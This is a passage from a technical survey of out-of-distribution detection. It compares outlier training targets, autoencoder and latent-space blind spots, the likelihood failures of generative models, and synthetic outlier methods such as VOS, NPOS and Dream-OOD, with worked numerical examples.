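| Uniform output | $D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,P(y\mid v))$ | Largest class probability is low |
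| Extra class | $-\log P(y=K+1\mid v)$ | Probability of the outlier class is high |
| Energy | $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(E(v))}}$ | Transformed energy $\varphi(E)$ is high |

The uniform target constrains only the differences between class outputs. With three classes, outputs of $(10, 10, 10)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ both give each class a probability of one third, so the loss is zero for both. Their energies are $-11.1$ and $-1.1$, so the energy target can distinguish them.

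Uniform output is also difficult to maintain far from the data. On each unbounded piece of a ReLU network, the largest class-score slopes would have to tie exactly, whereas an extra class only needs the largest slope. Vernekar and colleagues compared the two targets on their two Gaussian clouds, with training outliers placed close around them. The classifier trained for uniform output was highly confident about many points far from the data, while the one with an extra class labelled the distant test points as outliers. Both targets worked well when the training outliers covered the whole test area, so the advantage of the extra class here depended on having outliers only near the data.

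Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on images. They trained with SVHN as the outliers and tested on other datasets too. Their text also names SVHN as the in-distribution data, but the reported accuracy matches their CIFAR-10 classifier. Both training targets for outliers, an extra class and uniform output, gave an AUROC of over 99% on SVHN. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 5.2% with the extra class and 31.8% with uniform output, and the pattern was the same on LSUN and random noise. They concluded that an explicit outlier class overfits to the outliers seen in training.

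Vernekar and colleagues reply that the outliers may not have followed the boundary of the training data. They refer to generated outliers, but the test used real images of house numbers, which are even less likely to surround CIFAR-10 on all sides. Their reply is therefore plausible, and the result is weak evidence about how an extra class would perform if trained on well-spread outliers. Training for uniform output also failed in this test, since the ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 39.6% on TinyImageNet, higher than the classifiers trained with either target.

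The comparison by Du and colleagues is more informative because they kept the outlier source the same and changed only the target. On PASCAL VOC, FPR95 was 47.5% with the energy target and 65.3% with an extra class. The extra class did worse than the energy score without outlier training (56.9%), and it also reduced object detection accuracy. On driving scenes, the gap between the two targets was smaller, 44.3% against 53.0%. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra class making objects harder to classify.

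Another explanation is that VOS outliers pass only through the classifier's last layer, which is linear. The region a linear layer assigns to a class is convex, so an extra class for outliers cannot surround a cluster of training data without also including points inside it. Vernekar and colleagues' outliers are images that pass through the entire network, whose earlier layers can bend the boundary around the data. The extra class may therefore suit outliers in input space better than outliers in feature space. This remains unsettled because none of these papers compares all three targets on the same outliers.

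## Do unfamiliar inputs land away from the training data?

Latent-distance scores, and detectors trained on outliers sampled from latent space, both rely on the encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs outside the region that the training codes occupy. The ordinary autoencoder loss does not enforce this, because it is computed only on training inputs. The encoder may therefore map an unfamiliar input inside that region.

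### A linear autoencoder on the plane

Consider again the linear autoencoder that projects the plane onto the horizontal axis, and suppose its training data form a cloud around the origin with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. An input $(t, v)$ has the code $t$ and the reconstruction $(t, 0)$. Its latent distance is $|t|/2$ standard deviations, and its reconstruction error is $|v|$. Dividing the error by 0.5 puts it on the same scale as the latent distance, so a simple combined score is $|t|/2 + |v|/0.5$.

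| Input | Latent distance | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), an ordinary point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (100, 0) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Reconstruction error misses $(100, 0)$, as it did $(50, 0)$, and latent distance misses $(0, 5)$, as it did $(1, 5)$. The combined score detects both $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$.

It still misses other outliers. As in the two-cloud example, a point midway between two clumps of training codes has a latent distance of 0, and if it lies on the horizontal axis, its reconstruction error is 0 too. Nearest-neighbour distance can detect such a point. Detection is harder if every input has a third coordinate that is always 0 in training and that the autoencoder also discards. With the original cloud, the input $(0, 0, 0.5)$ then has a central code and an error of 0.5, like an ordinary training point, even though it lies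 outside the plane that contains all the training data. No latent distance can detect it, and neither can the length of the residual, but a score that weights the residual by direction, as MaRS does, could.

### Outliers that an autoencoder rebuilds well

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the problem with $(100, 0)$ affects every linear autoencoder. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions that PCA keeps, so that the reconstruction of a row vector $a$ is $aVV^\top$. Any input of the form $a = cV^\top$ then satisfies

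$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. The error is zero however long $c$ is. Starting from the outer edge of the projected data and moving outwards therefore gives inputs that are arbitrarily far from every training point and still have no error. The proof carries over to any linear autoencoder at its optimum, with or without bias terms.

Networks with ReLU units can behave the same way, because they too are linear far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes do not prove that every such network reconstructs distant inputs, since the encoder and decoder may not match there. They tested small autoencoders with a one-dimensional code on two-dimensional data, using 100 points per cluster. With ReLU units and one Gaussian cluster, reconstruction error was lower in an area well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied. With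 two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in some of the empty space between them.

Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided the distant errors. But with two clusters, a band in the gap between them had lower error than many training points. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

Bouman and Heskes then trained convolutional autoencoders with two-dimensional latent spaces on subsets of MNIST. They decoded points across the latent space into images, passed each image through the autoencoder again, and looked for images with low reconstruction error.

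- After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found a region of low error beyond the training codes. An image from it shared features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47.
- After training on 0 and 1, they found a very small region of low error where the two classes meet. It produced a mixture of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.
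- The second network also had a region of low error at the edge of the 1s, but this one decoded to an unusual diagonal 1, which a user would probably want the detector to accept.

Such failures occur even with a two-number code, which is far too short for the network to copy its input. Copying, which some researchers had blamed for the failures, therefore cannot be the only cause.

Latent distance would probably flag the image that lies beyond the 4s, 5s and 7s in latent space. The mixture of 0 and 1 is harder to detect because its code lies where two groups of training codes meet. Bouman and Heskes conclude that using distance or density in latent space does not always solve the problem.

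They trace most of the trouble to many inputs sharing the same latent point. In the linear example, every point on the vertical axis has the code 0. With 784 pixels and two latent coordinates, the images that share a code generally form a 782-dimensional set, which is flat for a linear encoder and curved otherwise. The decoder returns only one image for that code. This most directly affects latent distance, which gives every image in the set the same score. The zero errors also occur because the decoder's surface continues past the training data.

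Bouman and Heskes searched for images that the autoencoder would rebuild well, so their MNIST images prove that blind spots exist but don't show that natural outliers often fall into them. Denouden and colleagues' single-digit tests are better evidence on that point because the well-rebuilt outliers were real digits. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some blind spots vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. A detector can therefore work well on one set of test outliers and fail on another.

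Bouman and Heskes recommend that users at least check a trained autoencoder for regions of low reconstruction error outside the training data. A plot or grid search is enough for a two-dimensional latent space. For latent spaces with more dimensions, they suggest using gradient descent to search for such regions, but they did not test this. They also point to training methods that limit reconstruction outside the data, such as the normalized autoencoder. An attacker can also craft unfamiliar inputs that receive normal scores.

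### Unfamiliar images near the centre of a VAE's latent space

Csiszárik and colleagues directly tested where real outliers land in the latent space of a VAE. Before adding any negative samples, they trained ordinary VAEs on clothing images and used digits as the outliers. They measured reconstruction with either a Bernoulli model, which treats each pixel value as the probability that the pixel is white, or a Gaussian model, which uses squared error.

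| Noise model | AUROC, KL divergence from the prior | AUROC, estimated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 61% | 46% |
| Gaussian | 26% | 98% |

With the Gaussian model, the latent codes of the digits usually matched the prior better than those of the clothing images, so the latent score ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The likelihood, which also includes the reconstruction term, separated the same datasets almost perfectly. Switching to the Bernoulli model improved the latent score but made the likelihood much worse at separating the datasets.

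Performance also depends on which dataset is the ID data and which supplies the outliers. With digits as the ID data and clothing as the outliers, the latent score had an AUROC of 71% to 73%. This may be because a digit contains less detail than a picture of a coat, so the encoder has less information to encode and its output stays closer to the prior.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

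Many generative models can estimate an input's likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. These models can give high likelihoods to inputs unlike their training data, although one might expect low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this for several common pairs of image datasets in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

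Nalisnick and colleagues worked mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a code of the same length, and its likelihood has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The latent term measures how probable the code is under a standard Gaussian. The volume term measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure therefore means a higher likelihood.

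| Training data | Own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The house numbers therefore had densities around $2^{3300}$ times as high as those of the model's own test images. An image of one constant colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The failure also occurred in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping training early. When Glow was trained on SVHN instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

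In the ordinary Glow, the latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term outweighed this difference. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version whose volume term is the same for every image, and the house numbers still had the higher likelihood. With a standard Gaussian prior, the latent term is $-\lVert z\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. The house numbers' codes in this network must therefore have been closer to the origin, on average, than those of the training images, contrary to the assumption that unfamiliar inputs land further out.

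### Explanations for the likelihood failure

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the failure to variance. If the training data $p^*$ and the outliers $q$ have the same mean $x_0$, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

Near a peak in the likelihood, the second derivative is negative, so outliers with less variance than the training data have a higher expected likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colour channels, so its distribution sits inside CIFAR-10's. Reducing the contrast of images also raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts.

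Suppose that, in one dimension, the training data have mean 0 and variance 4, and the outliers have mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect model of the training data gives the outliers an average log-likelihood $(4-1)/(2\times4) = 0.375$ higher than that of the training data. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 1,152.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN house numbers. The noise pushed their likelihood below that of CIFAR-10, but their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, although the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064 instead. SVHN would have the lower pixel variance in either case, so variance is not a general explanation. It may still apply to the constant-volume Glow, which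 this experiment did not cover and for which Nalisnick and colleagues worked out the formula in detail.

The recent evidence better supports simplicity as the explanation. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and compared the rankings with how well JPEG compresses each image. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which also predicts pixels in sequence. Smooth, plain images came first and cluttered ones last. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also found that Glow's failure on SVHN was worst when the training data were more complex than the unfamiliar data.

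Lu and colleagues also retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex. The new density rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00. Even after training on a single complex image, the correlation was at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, though only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. These models gave high densities to simple images unlike anything in their training sets. An untrained Glow's rankings correlated at 0.48 with those of the fully trained Glow, while the other two untrained models showed almost no correlation, so the architecture explains only part of the effect. Lu and colleagues do not determine what causes it.

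A related explanation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, start from an identity for a model $P_\theta$ trained on data from $P$, with outliers from $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\Vert P_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(P\Vert P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

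If the model is perfect, the second divergence is zero, and the outliers have the higher expected likelihood whenever $H(P) - H(Q)$ exceeds $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\Vert P)$. In the one-dimensional example, the entropy difference is 0.693 and the divergence is 0.318, which leaves the same gap of 0.375, and better training would not remove it.

Kim and colleagues show that, under independence assumptions, the reversal can be larger when there are more dimensions. Reducing images from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 8.4% to 34.9% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, which is still worse than chance, and lowered it from 99.3% to 86.2% with the roles reversed. This fits the theory, but discarding information could also move both figures towards 50%.

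Their results on tabular data are more persuasive. Across 47 datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, a flow's likelihood had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods (85.8%) and scored below 50% on only one dataset. It also beat the other deep methods on nine of ten collections of features from pretrained image and language models. Density in a compact latent or feature space may therefore be safer to use than density over pixels. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) applies the entropy account by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored ID examples. This restores the expected order of likelihoods on standard benchmarks, although the comparison with stored examples may account for much of the improvement.

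Typicality is another explanation, and it follows from the thin shell described earlier. A typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from using this test with a diffusion model, with SVHN among the outliers. On tabular data, however, Kim and colleagues found that the plain likelihood did better. The test also cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods match those of the training data.

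Another problem with density is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) gives the example of a positive quantity $y$ whose density is proportional to $e^{-ky}$ and peaks at zero. If we record $z = \sqrt{y}$ instead, the density is proportional to $ze^{-kz^2}$, which is zero at the same point, so the measurement with the highest density in $y$ has the lowest density in $z$. A nonlinear change to a latent space can likewise change which codes count as remote.

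Amram and colleagues also describe a bias towards simple data in the reconstruction error of plain autoencoders, similar to the likelihood failure. An autoencoder trained on ordinary particle jets flags jets from top quarks, which have a more complex structure, but one trained on top-quark jets struggles to flag ordinary jets.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to likelihood on more general grounds. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of the training data gives only the denominator. Suppose the ID data have mean 0, the outliers have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left gives 92.1%, because its density falls steadily toward the outliers. Choosing this wrong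 model requires knowing where the outliers lie, so the example shows a limit on what likelihood can achieve, not a practical alternative.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same code. In an autoencoder, it results from the loss of dimensions, as with $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. Training a classifier can also discard detail that does not help separate the classes.

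Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the outliers. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from networks trained on ImageNet. It still could not fully separate difficult outliers. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5% below a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better, so the figure is an estimate of how much the ID and OOD features overlap, not a strict limit.

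They also found that even when the features did contain the necessary information, finding the most useful directions required the OOD data. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by over ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one kind of outlier often made another kind harder to detect. Adding a score based on the classifier's outputs did not reliably help, because the outputs depend on the same features.

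Several remedies constrain the encoder so that distances between codes roughly follow distances between inputs:

$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert \;\le\; U\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad L > 0$$

The lower bound prevents two different inputs from sharing a code, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from moving the code very far. One method builds the encoder from layers of the form $x + g(x)$, where the output of $g$ changes by at most $c < 1$ times the change in its input. Each layer then preserves at least a fraction $1-c$ of the distance between two inputs. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of the original distance, so the guarantee can be weak in a deep network. Another method adds a training penalty wherever a small change in the input moves the code too little or too much. One can also attach a decoder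 to a classifier and train the features to rebuild the input, which encourages the network to keep details that classification does not need.

No continuous encoder can satisfy the lower bound for every pair of inputs if its code is shorter than the input. An autoencoder can at best preserve distances along the surface where the data lie. A flow avoids giving different inputs the same code by keeping the code as long as the input, yet the constant-volume Glow still placed house numbers nearer the centre than its training images. Keeping codes distinct therefore does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs land outside the training region.

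### Which outliers each approach can detect

Unfamiliar inputs often land away from the training data, but an encoder can also place them at the centre of the training codes or on top of a familiar class. Each approach therefore misses different kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Kind of outlier | Reconstruction error | Latent or feature distance | Training on synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs only in what the encoder discards, like (0, 5) | Detects it if the residual is large or unusual in direction | Misses it | Can detect it if the detector takes the whole input, but not if it takes only the code |
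| Continues a training pattern past its usual range, like (100, 0) | Misses it if the decoder extrapolates well | Detects it | Can detect it if the training outliers cover that side of the data |
| Mixes features of two classes | Misses it if the decoder can produce the mixture | Detects it only if few training codes lie nearby and the score measures local distance | Can detect it if the training outliers cover the gap between classes |
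| Is simpler than the training data | Often misses it | Can miss it if its code lies near the centre | Can detect it if the training outliers are similar enough |
| Shares a classifier's features with a known class | Can detect it with a decoder that rebuilds the input | Misses it | Misses it if the outliers exist only in feature space; outliers in input space can train the encoder to separate the two |

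Synthetic outliers can cover the most cases, but only in regions where someone has sampled them. All three approaches can miss an input that mixes two classes if the decoder reconstructs it well, its code lies close to training codes, and no synthetic outliers were sampled from the border between the classes.

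## Keeping the outlier region separate from the training data

A detector trained on synthetic outliers learns to reject whatever resembles them. If some of those outliers overlap with real training data, it also learns to reject inputs it should accept. Sampling outliers far from one class does not prevent this, because a point far from that class can still lie among the training examples of another.

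### How synthetic outliers overlap the data

The outlier region can overlap the training data in three ways. A boundary can leave some of the data outside, one class's boundary can cross another class, and a latent code far from those of the training data can decode to an ordinary input.

The ellipsoid method of Vernekar and colleagues places outliers on the boundary that encloses 95% of a class's codes, so the other 5% lie beyond it. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so about 300 per digit would have codes further out than the outliers. A 99% boundary would reduce this to about 60, but a larger boundary is more likely to reach a neighbouring class.

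The two-cloud example gives a sense of how often that happens. Each class has a 95% circle of radius $R = 2.45$, and the centres are $\Delta = 4$ apart. Take a point on the left-hand circle, at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of the right-hand centre. Its squared distance from the right-hand centre is

$$R^2 + \Delta^2 - 2R\Delta\cos\theta$$

This is less than $R^2$ when $\cos\theta > \Delta/(2R) = 0.82$, or when $\theta$ is below about 35°. Counting both sides, that is 70° of the 360°, so about a fifth of the first class's circle lies inside the second's. The point furthest inside, $(0.45, 0)$, is 1.55 units from the right-hand centre, and 30% of the second class's codes are further out than that. The circles separate only when the centres are more than $2R = 4.9$ apart. With 99% circles, the share inside rises to 27% and the required distance to 6.1.

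Moving the outliers further from their own class does not solve the problem. VOS keeps the least likely of 10,000 points drawn from a class's Gaussian. In this example, that point would typically lie about 4.3 units from the class's centre. A point at that distance would fall inside the other class's circle in 19% of directions. If it lay directly to the right of the left-hand centre, it would be at $(2.29, 0)$, almost at the centre of the other class.

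In higher dimensions, a smaller share of the boundary crosses the other class, because most directions from a centre are nearly perpendicular to the line between the two centres. But the centres must be much farther apart for the boundaries to separate completely. The table assumes the same round clouds with centres 4 units apart.

| Latent dimensions | Share of one class's 95% boundary inside the other's | Distance between centres needed to avoid overlap |
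|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8% | 7.9 |
| 64 | 4% | 18.3 |

With ten classes, each boundary can cross up to nine others, so the total overlap can still be large.

A code far from every class can still decode to an ordinary input. Image decoders often end in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose one latent coordinate sets a pixel's brightness in this way, and the training codes go up to 4. The pixel's value is 0.982 at 4 and 0.9997 at 8, so a code twice as far out gives almost the same image. Bouman and Heskes' unusual diagonal 1 is a similar case, and training on it as an outlier would teach the detector to reject a legitimate digit.

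### Checking candidates against every class

The simplest remedy for overlap between classes is to discard any candidate outlier that falls inside any class's boundary. In the two-cloud example, this removes the fifth of each circle that crosses into the other class, and the remaining outliers trace the outer edge of the combined shape. About 124 candidates yield 100 outliers, so the extra work is small.

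This check leaves the lens-shaped area between the classes without outliers. The origin lies in that area and may decode to a blend of the two classes, which the detector will not have been trained to reject. Real codes of both classes also lie there, so no rule based on position alone could reject the blends and keep all the data. The check also does not address the 5% of each class that lies outside its boundary.

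In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) added a similar check to VOS, which works in a classifier's feature space. They discarded any outlier that had a higher likelihood under another class's Gaussian than under its own class's. They also tested a new method that models all the classes together. The in-distribution data were again PASCAL VOC, and the test outliers came from two other image collections.

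| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.2% | 52.7% | 2.4 hours |
| VOS with the check | 45.6% | 48.0% | 7.4 hours |
| One flow for all classes | 44.2% | 45.1% | 2.2 hours |

Checking against the other classes helped on both collections, which suggests that overlap between classes does some harm in practice. The size of the benefit on OpenImages is uncertain, however. In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues report an FPR95 of 48.3% for VOS on that collection, and the check improves on that figure by only 0.4 percentage points. Sinkhorn outlier generation, covered in the next section, instead builds a class constraint into the sampling.

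### Flow-based feature synthesis

The flow in the last row of the table is a normalizing flow of the kind that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, but it models an object detector's features instead of pixels. Kumar and colleagues trained it on the features of all known objects together, so a point with low likelihood should be unusual for every class, not just for one. The method generates outliers as follows:

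1. Train the flow on the features of known objects for a fixed number of steps.
2. Draw 200 points from the flow's Gaussian latent space and run the flow backwards to turn them into feature vectors.
3. Compute the exact likelihood of each vector under the flow.
4. Keep the least likely vector as an outlier, and train the detector to give it a high energy, as in VOS.

Keeping more than one of the 200 samples made detection worse. Kumar and colleagues explain that some of the additional points had high likelihoods and lay well inside the training data. If the flow models the data perfectly, its samples have the same distribution as real features, so keeping the least likely 1 in 200 marks off a region that holds about 0.5% of the training data, while keeping 20 marks off about 10%. The acceptance rate therefore sets how much of the training data falls in the outlier region, as the 95% boundary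 does.

They also tried to place outliers exactly at the edge of the data. This version starts from samples of the flow and moves them step by step towards lower likelihood:

$$v \leftarrow v - \tau\,\frac{\partial \log p(v)}{\partial v}$$

where $\tau$ is the step size. It stops when the average log-likelihood of the samples falls to that of the least likely training feature. This performed worse than keeping the least likely of 200, and one reason may be that the stopping rule uses an average. If the target is −10, two samples at −4 and −16 satisfy it, although the sample at −4 is still among the data. Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of spread when they generated many outliers at once. Testing each sample separately would remove those that remain inside.

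The advantage over VOS depends on the type of flow. Glow, which was chosen after a comparison of four types on MS-COCO, had an FPR95 of 44.2% on that collection. Two of the others had 48.2% and 48.3%, no better than VOS. Because the flow was chosen using one of the test collections, the MS-COCO result is probably somewhat optimistic. A joint model removes overlap between classes only if its likelihoods are accurate in the sparse areas, where it has the fewest training examples.

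### Non-parametric outlier synthesis

Neighbour distances offer a way to find the edge of the data without fitting any density model. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, use them to generate outliers in a classifier's feature space. Their method, NPOS, replaces the Gaussian assumption of VOS with these steps:

1. Keep a queue of recent training features for each class, and divide each feature vector by its length when measuring distances.
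2. Compute each feature's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and select those with the largest distances as boundary examples. In one setting, this meant 300 examples per class.
3. Around each boundary example $h(x_i)$, draw candidates $v \sim \mathcal{N}(h(x_i), \sigma^2 I)$, for instance 1,000 of them.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest distance to its own $k$-th nearest training feature.
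5. Train a small network to distinguish the kept candidates from real features, while training the classifier at the same time.

The two-cloud example can illustrate these steps if we leave out the division by length. A code at $(4.5, 0)$ has few neighbours, so it would probably count as a boundary example. NPOS would then sample candidates around it in all directions, perhaps at $(4.1, 0.2)$ and $(5.0, -0.1)$. It would keep $(5.0, -0.1)$, because $(4.1, 0.2)$ is closer to the cloud and has nearer neighbours.

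By default, NPOS measures neighbour distances only within the candidate's own class, so a candidate far from that class could still land inside another, as with VOS. Tao and colleagues also tested a version that measures distance to the features of all classes. Its FPR95 was 8.0%, compared with 5.8% for the default. But the default averaged 7.4% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so checking against all classes made no clear difference. This may be because NPOS trains the features of each class to gather tightly around a central vector, which leaves more room between classes.

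These figures come from experiments with 100 classes of ImageNet as the ID data, four other image collections as the outliers, and a pretrained image model called CLIP. Tao and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, varying the classification loss and the source of the outliers separately. The table shows average FPR95.

| Source of outliers | Ordinary classification loss | Loss that makes classes compact |
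|---|---|---|
| Class Gaussians, as in VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Neighbour distances, as in NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

With the ordinary loss, sampling by neighbour distance improved on VOS by just over one percentage point, and plain nearest-neighbour detection without any outliers did equally well, at 17.9%. Most of the benefit appeared only when the classes were compact, so how an encoder arranges the data may matter as much as the sampling rule.

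The results on other datasets were more mixed. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 37.9%, against 41.3% for VOS with the same compact features, and it did worse than VOS on two of the four outlier collections. In networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, NPOS averaged 10.2% and VOS 27.9%. But Sun and colleagues' contrastively trained nearest-neighbour detector had already averaged 11.1% on outliers from the same five collections, without any synthetic outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, NPOS lowered the average from 68.2% to 40.8% but raised the FPR95 on photographs of places from 30.0% to 80.4%.

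Tao and colleagues found that varying $k$ from 100 to 500 had little effect on NPOS. They also varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ from 0.01 to 10. Moderate values all worked, but very wide noise made detection worse, which they attribute to outliers that overlap the training data. In a space with many dimensions, though, wide noise may instead place outliers too far from the data to mark its edge. With 100 dimensions and a variance of 10, the noise vector has a typical length of about 32, while each normalised training feature has a length of 1. Unless the method rescales the candidates, most of them would lie far from all the data.

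FPR95 was 19.3% with 600 candidates per boundary example, 5.8% with 1,000 and 10.6% with 1,400. If the candidates' distances are roughly Gaussian, drawing 1,000 instead of 600 increases the largest distance by only about 0.15 standard deviations. That seems too small to explain a threefold difference in FPR95, so some of the variation probably has another cause.

### Dream-OOD

Dream-OOD (2023), which Du describes in detail, makes its outliers visible by using a text-to-image diffusion model as the decoder:

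1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each class gather around the vector with which the diffusion model represents that class's name.
2. Find features at the edge of a class and sample new vectors around them, much as in NPOS.
3. Give each sampled vector to the diffusion model in place of the class name, and let it generate an image.
4. Train a classifier to treat the generated images as outliers.

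The later steps depend on the first because a diffusion model can use features as prompts only if they share a space with its word vectors, and an ordinary classifier's features don't. The model generates a strawberry from the vector for "strawberry", and it should generate something that only partly resembles one from a vector some distance away.

Du gives several kinds of evidence that the results are outliers. Plots show the sampled vectors at the edges of the classes, and example images of classes such as beaver, apron and strawberry show how the results change with the width of the noise. Detection tests use 100 ImageNet classes and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, and compare this sampling with simpler alternatives, such as mixing the vectors of two classes.

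This evidence is mostly indirect. The plots show where the vectors lie but not where the images do, and a diffusion model trained to produce recognisable objects may turn a slightly displaced vector into an ordinary strawberry. Better detection does not prove that the outliers are well placed either, because outliers can improve detection without being well placed, as pure noise did in the tests of VOS. Looking at the images is the most direct test, and making this possible is the main advantage of decoding.

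An extension called Dream-ID uses the same process to generate ordinary images for training, but samples vectors from inside a class instead of from its edge. The same decoder produces both these images and the outliers, so an image's label depends only on where its vector was sampled. If the sampling boundary is wrong, ordinary images will be labeled as outliers.

### Latent points have no true labels

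Measuring overlap would require knowing which latent points are actually out-of-distribution. Datasets label inputs, but a point sampled from latent space doesn't correspond to any input in a dataset, so it has no label. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identified this as a main obstacle to testing latent-space detectors and proposed a substitute for the missing labels.

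They trained a VAE with several alternative decoders on clothing images and sampled 10,000 latent points from a very wide Gaussian. They decoded each point into 32 images and showed these to five clothing classifiers. Each point then received a score for how much the classifiers disagreed:

$$Q = H\Big(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j\Big) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} H(p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector of class probabilities from classifier $j$, and $H$ is entropy. The score for a latent point is the average of $Q$ over its decoded images. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato defined the 5,000 points with the lowest scores as in-distribution and the other 5,000 as out-of-distribution.

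The score $Q$ measures disagreement between classifiers but not uncertainty they share. Suppose one classifier gives an image a 100% probability of being a coat and a second gives it a 100% probability of being a shoe. The average prediction is an even split, and $Q$ is 0.69. If both instead give coat and shoe 50% each, the average is the same, but $Q$ is zero. A blend of two classes would therefore count as in-distribution if every classifier gave it the same even split, although such blends are among the outliers that a detector most needs to catch.

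The even division is also arbitrary. The sampling Gaussian had a standard deviation of 100 in each direction, while the VAE's prior has a standard deviation of 1. If the training codes roughly follow the prior, a typical sampled point lies about 100 times as far from the origin as a typical training code. Even in a two-dimensional latent space, only about 3 of the 10,000 sampled points would fall inside the 95% circle, but the procedure labels 5,000 as in-distribution.

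On this test, disagreement among the decoders predicted the labels better than two scores based on latent position. One measured distance from the shell where most of the prior's probability lies, and the other used the density of the aggregate posterior. This is some evidence that remote codes differ in what they decode to, and that position alone does not predict the difference. But the test probably favours the disagreement score, because that score and the labels both measure disagreement within a group of networks and both use images from the same decoders. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato present the procedure as a first step.

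### Low density depends on the coordinates

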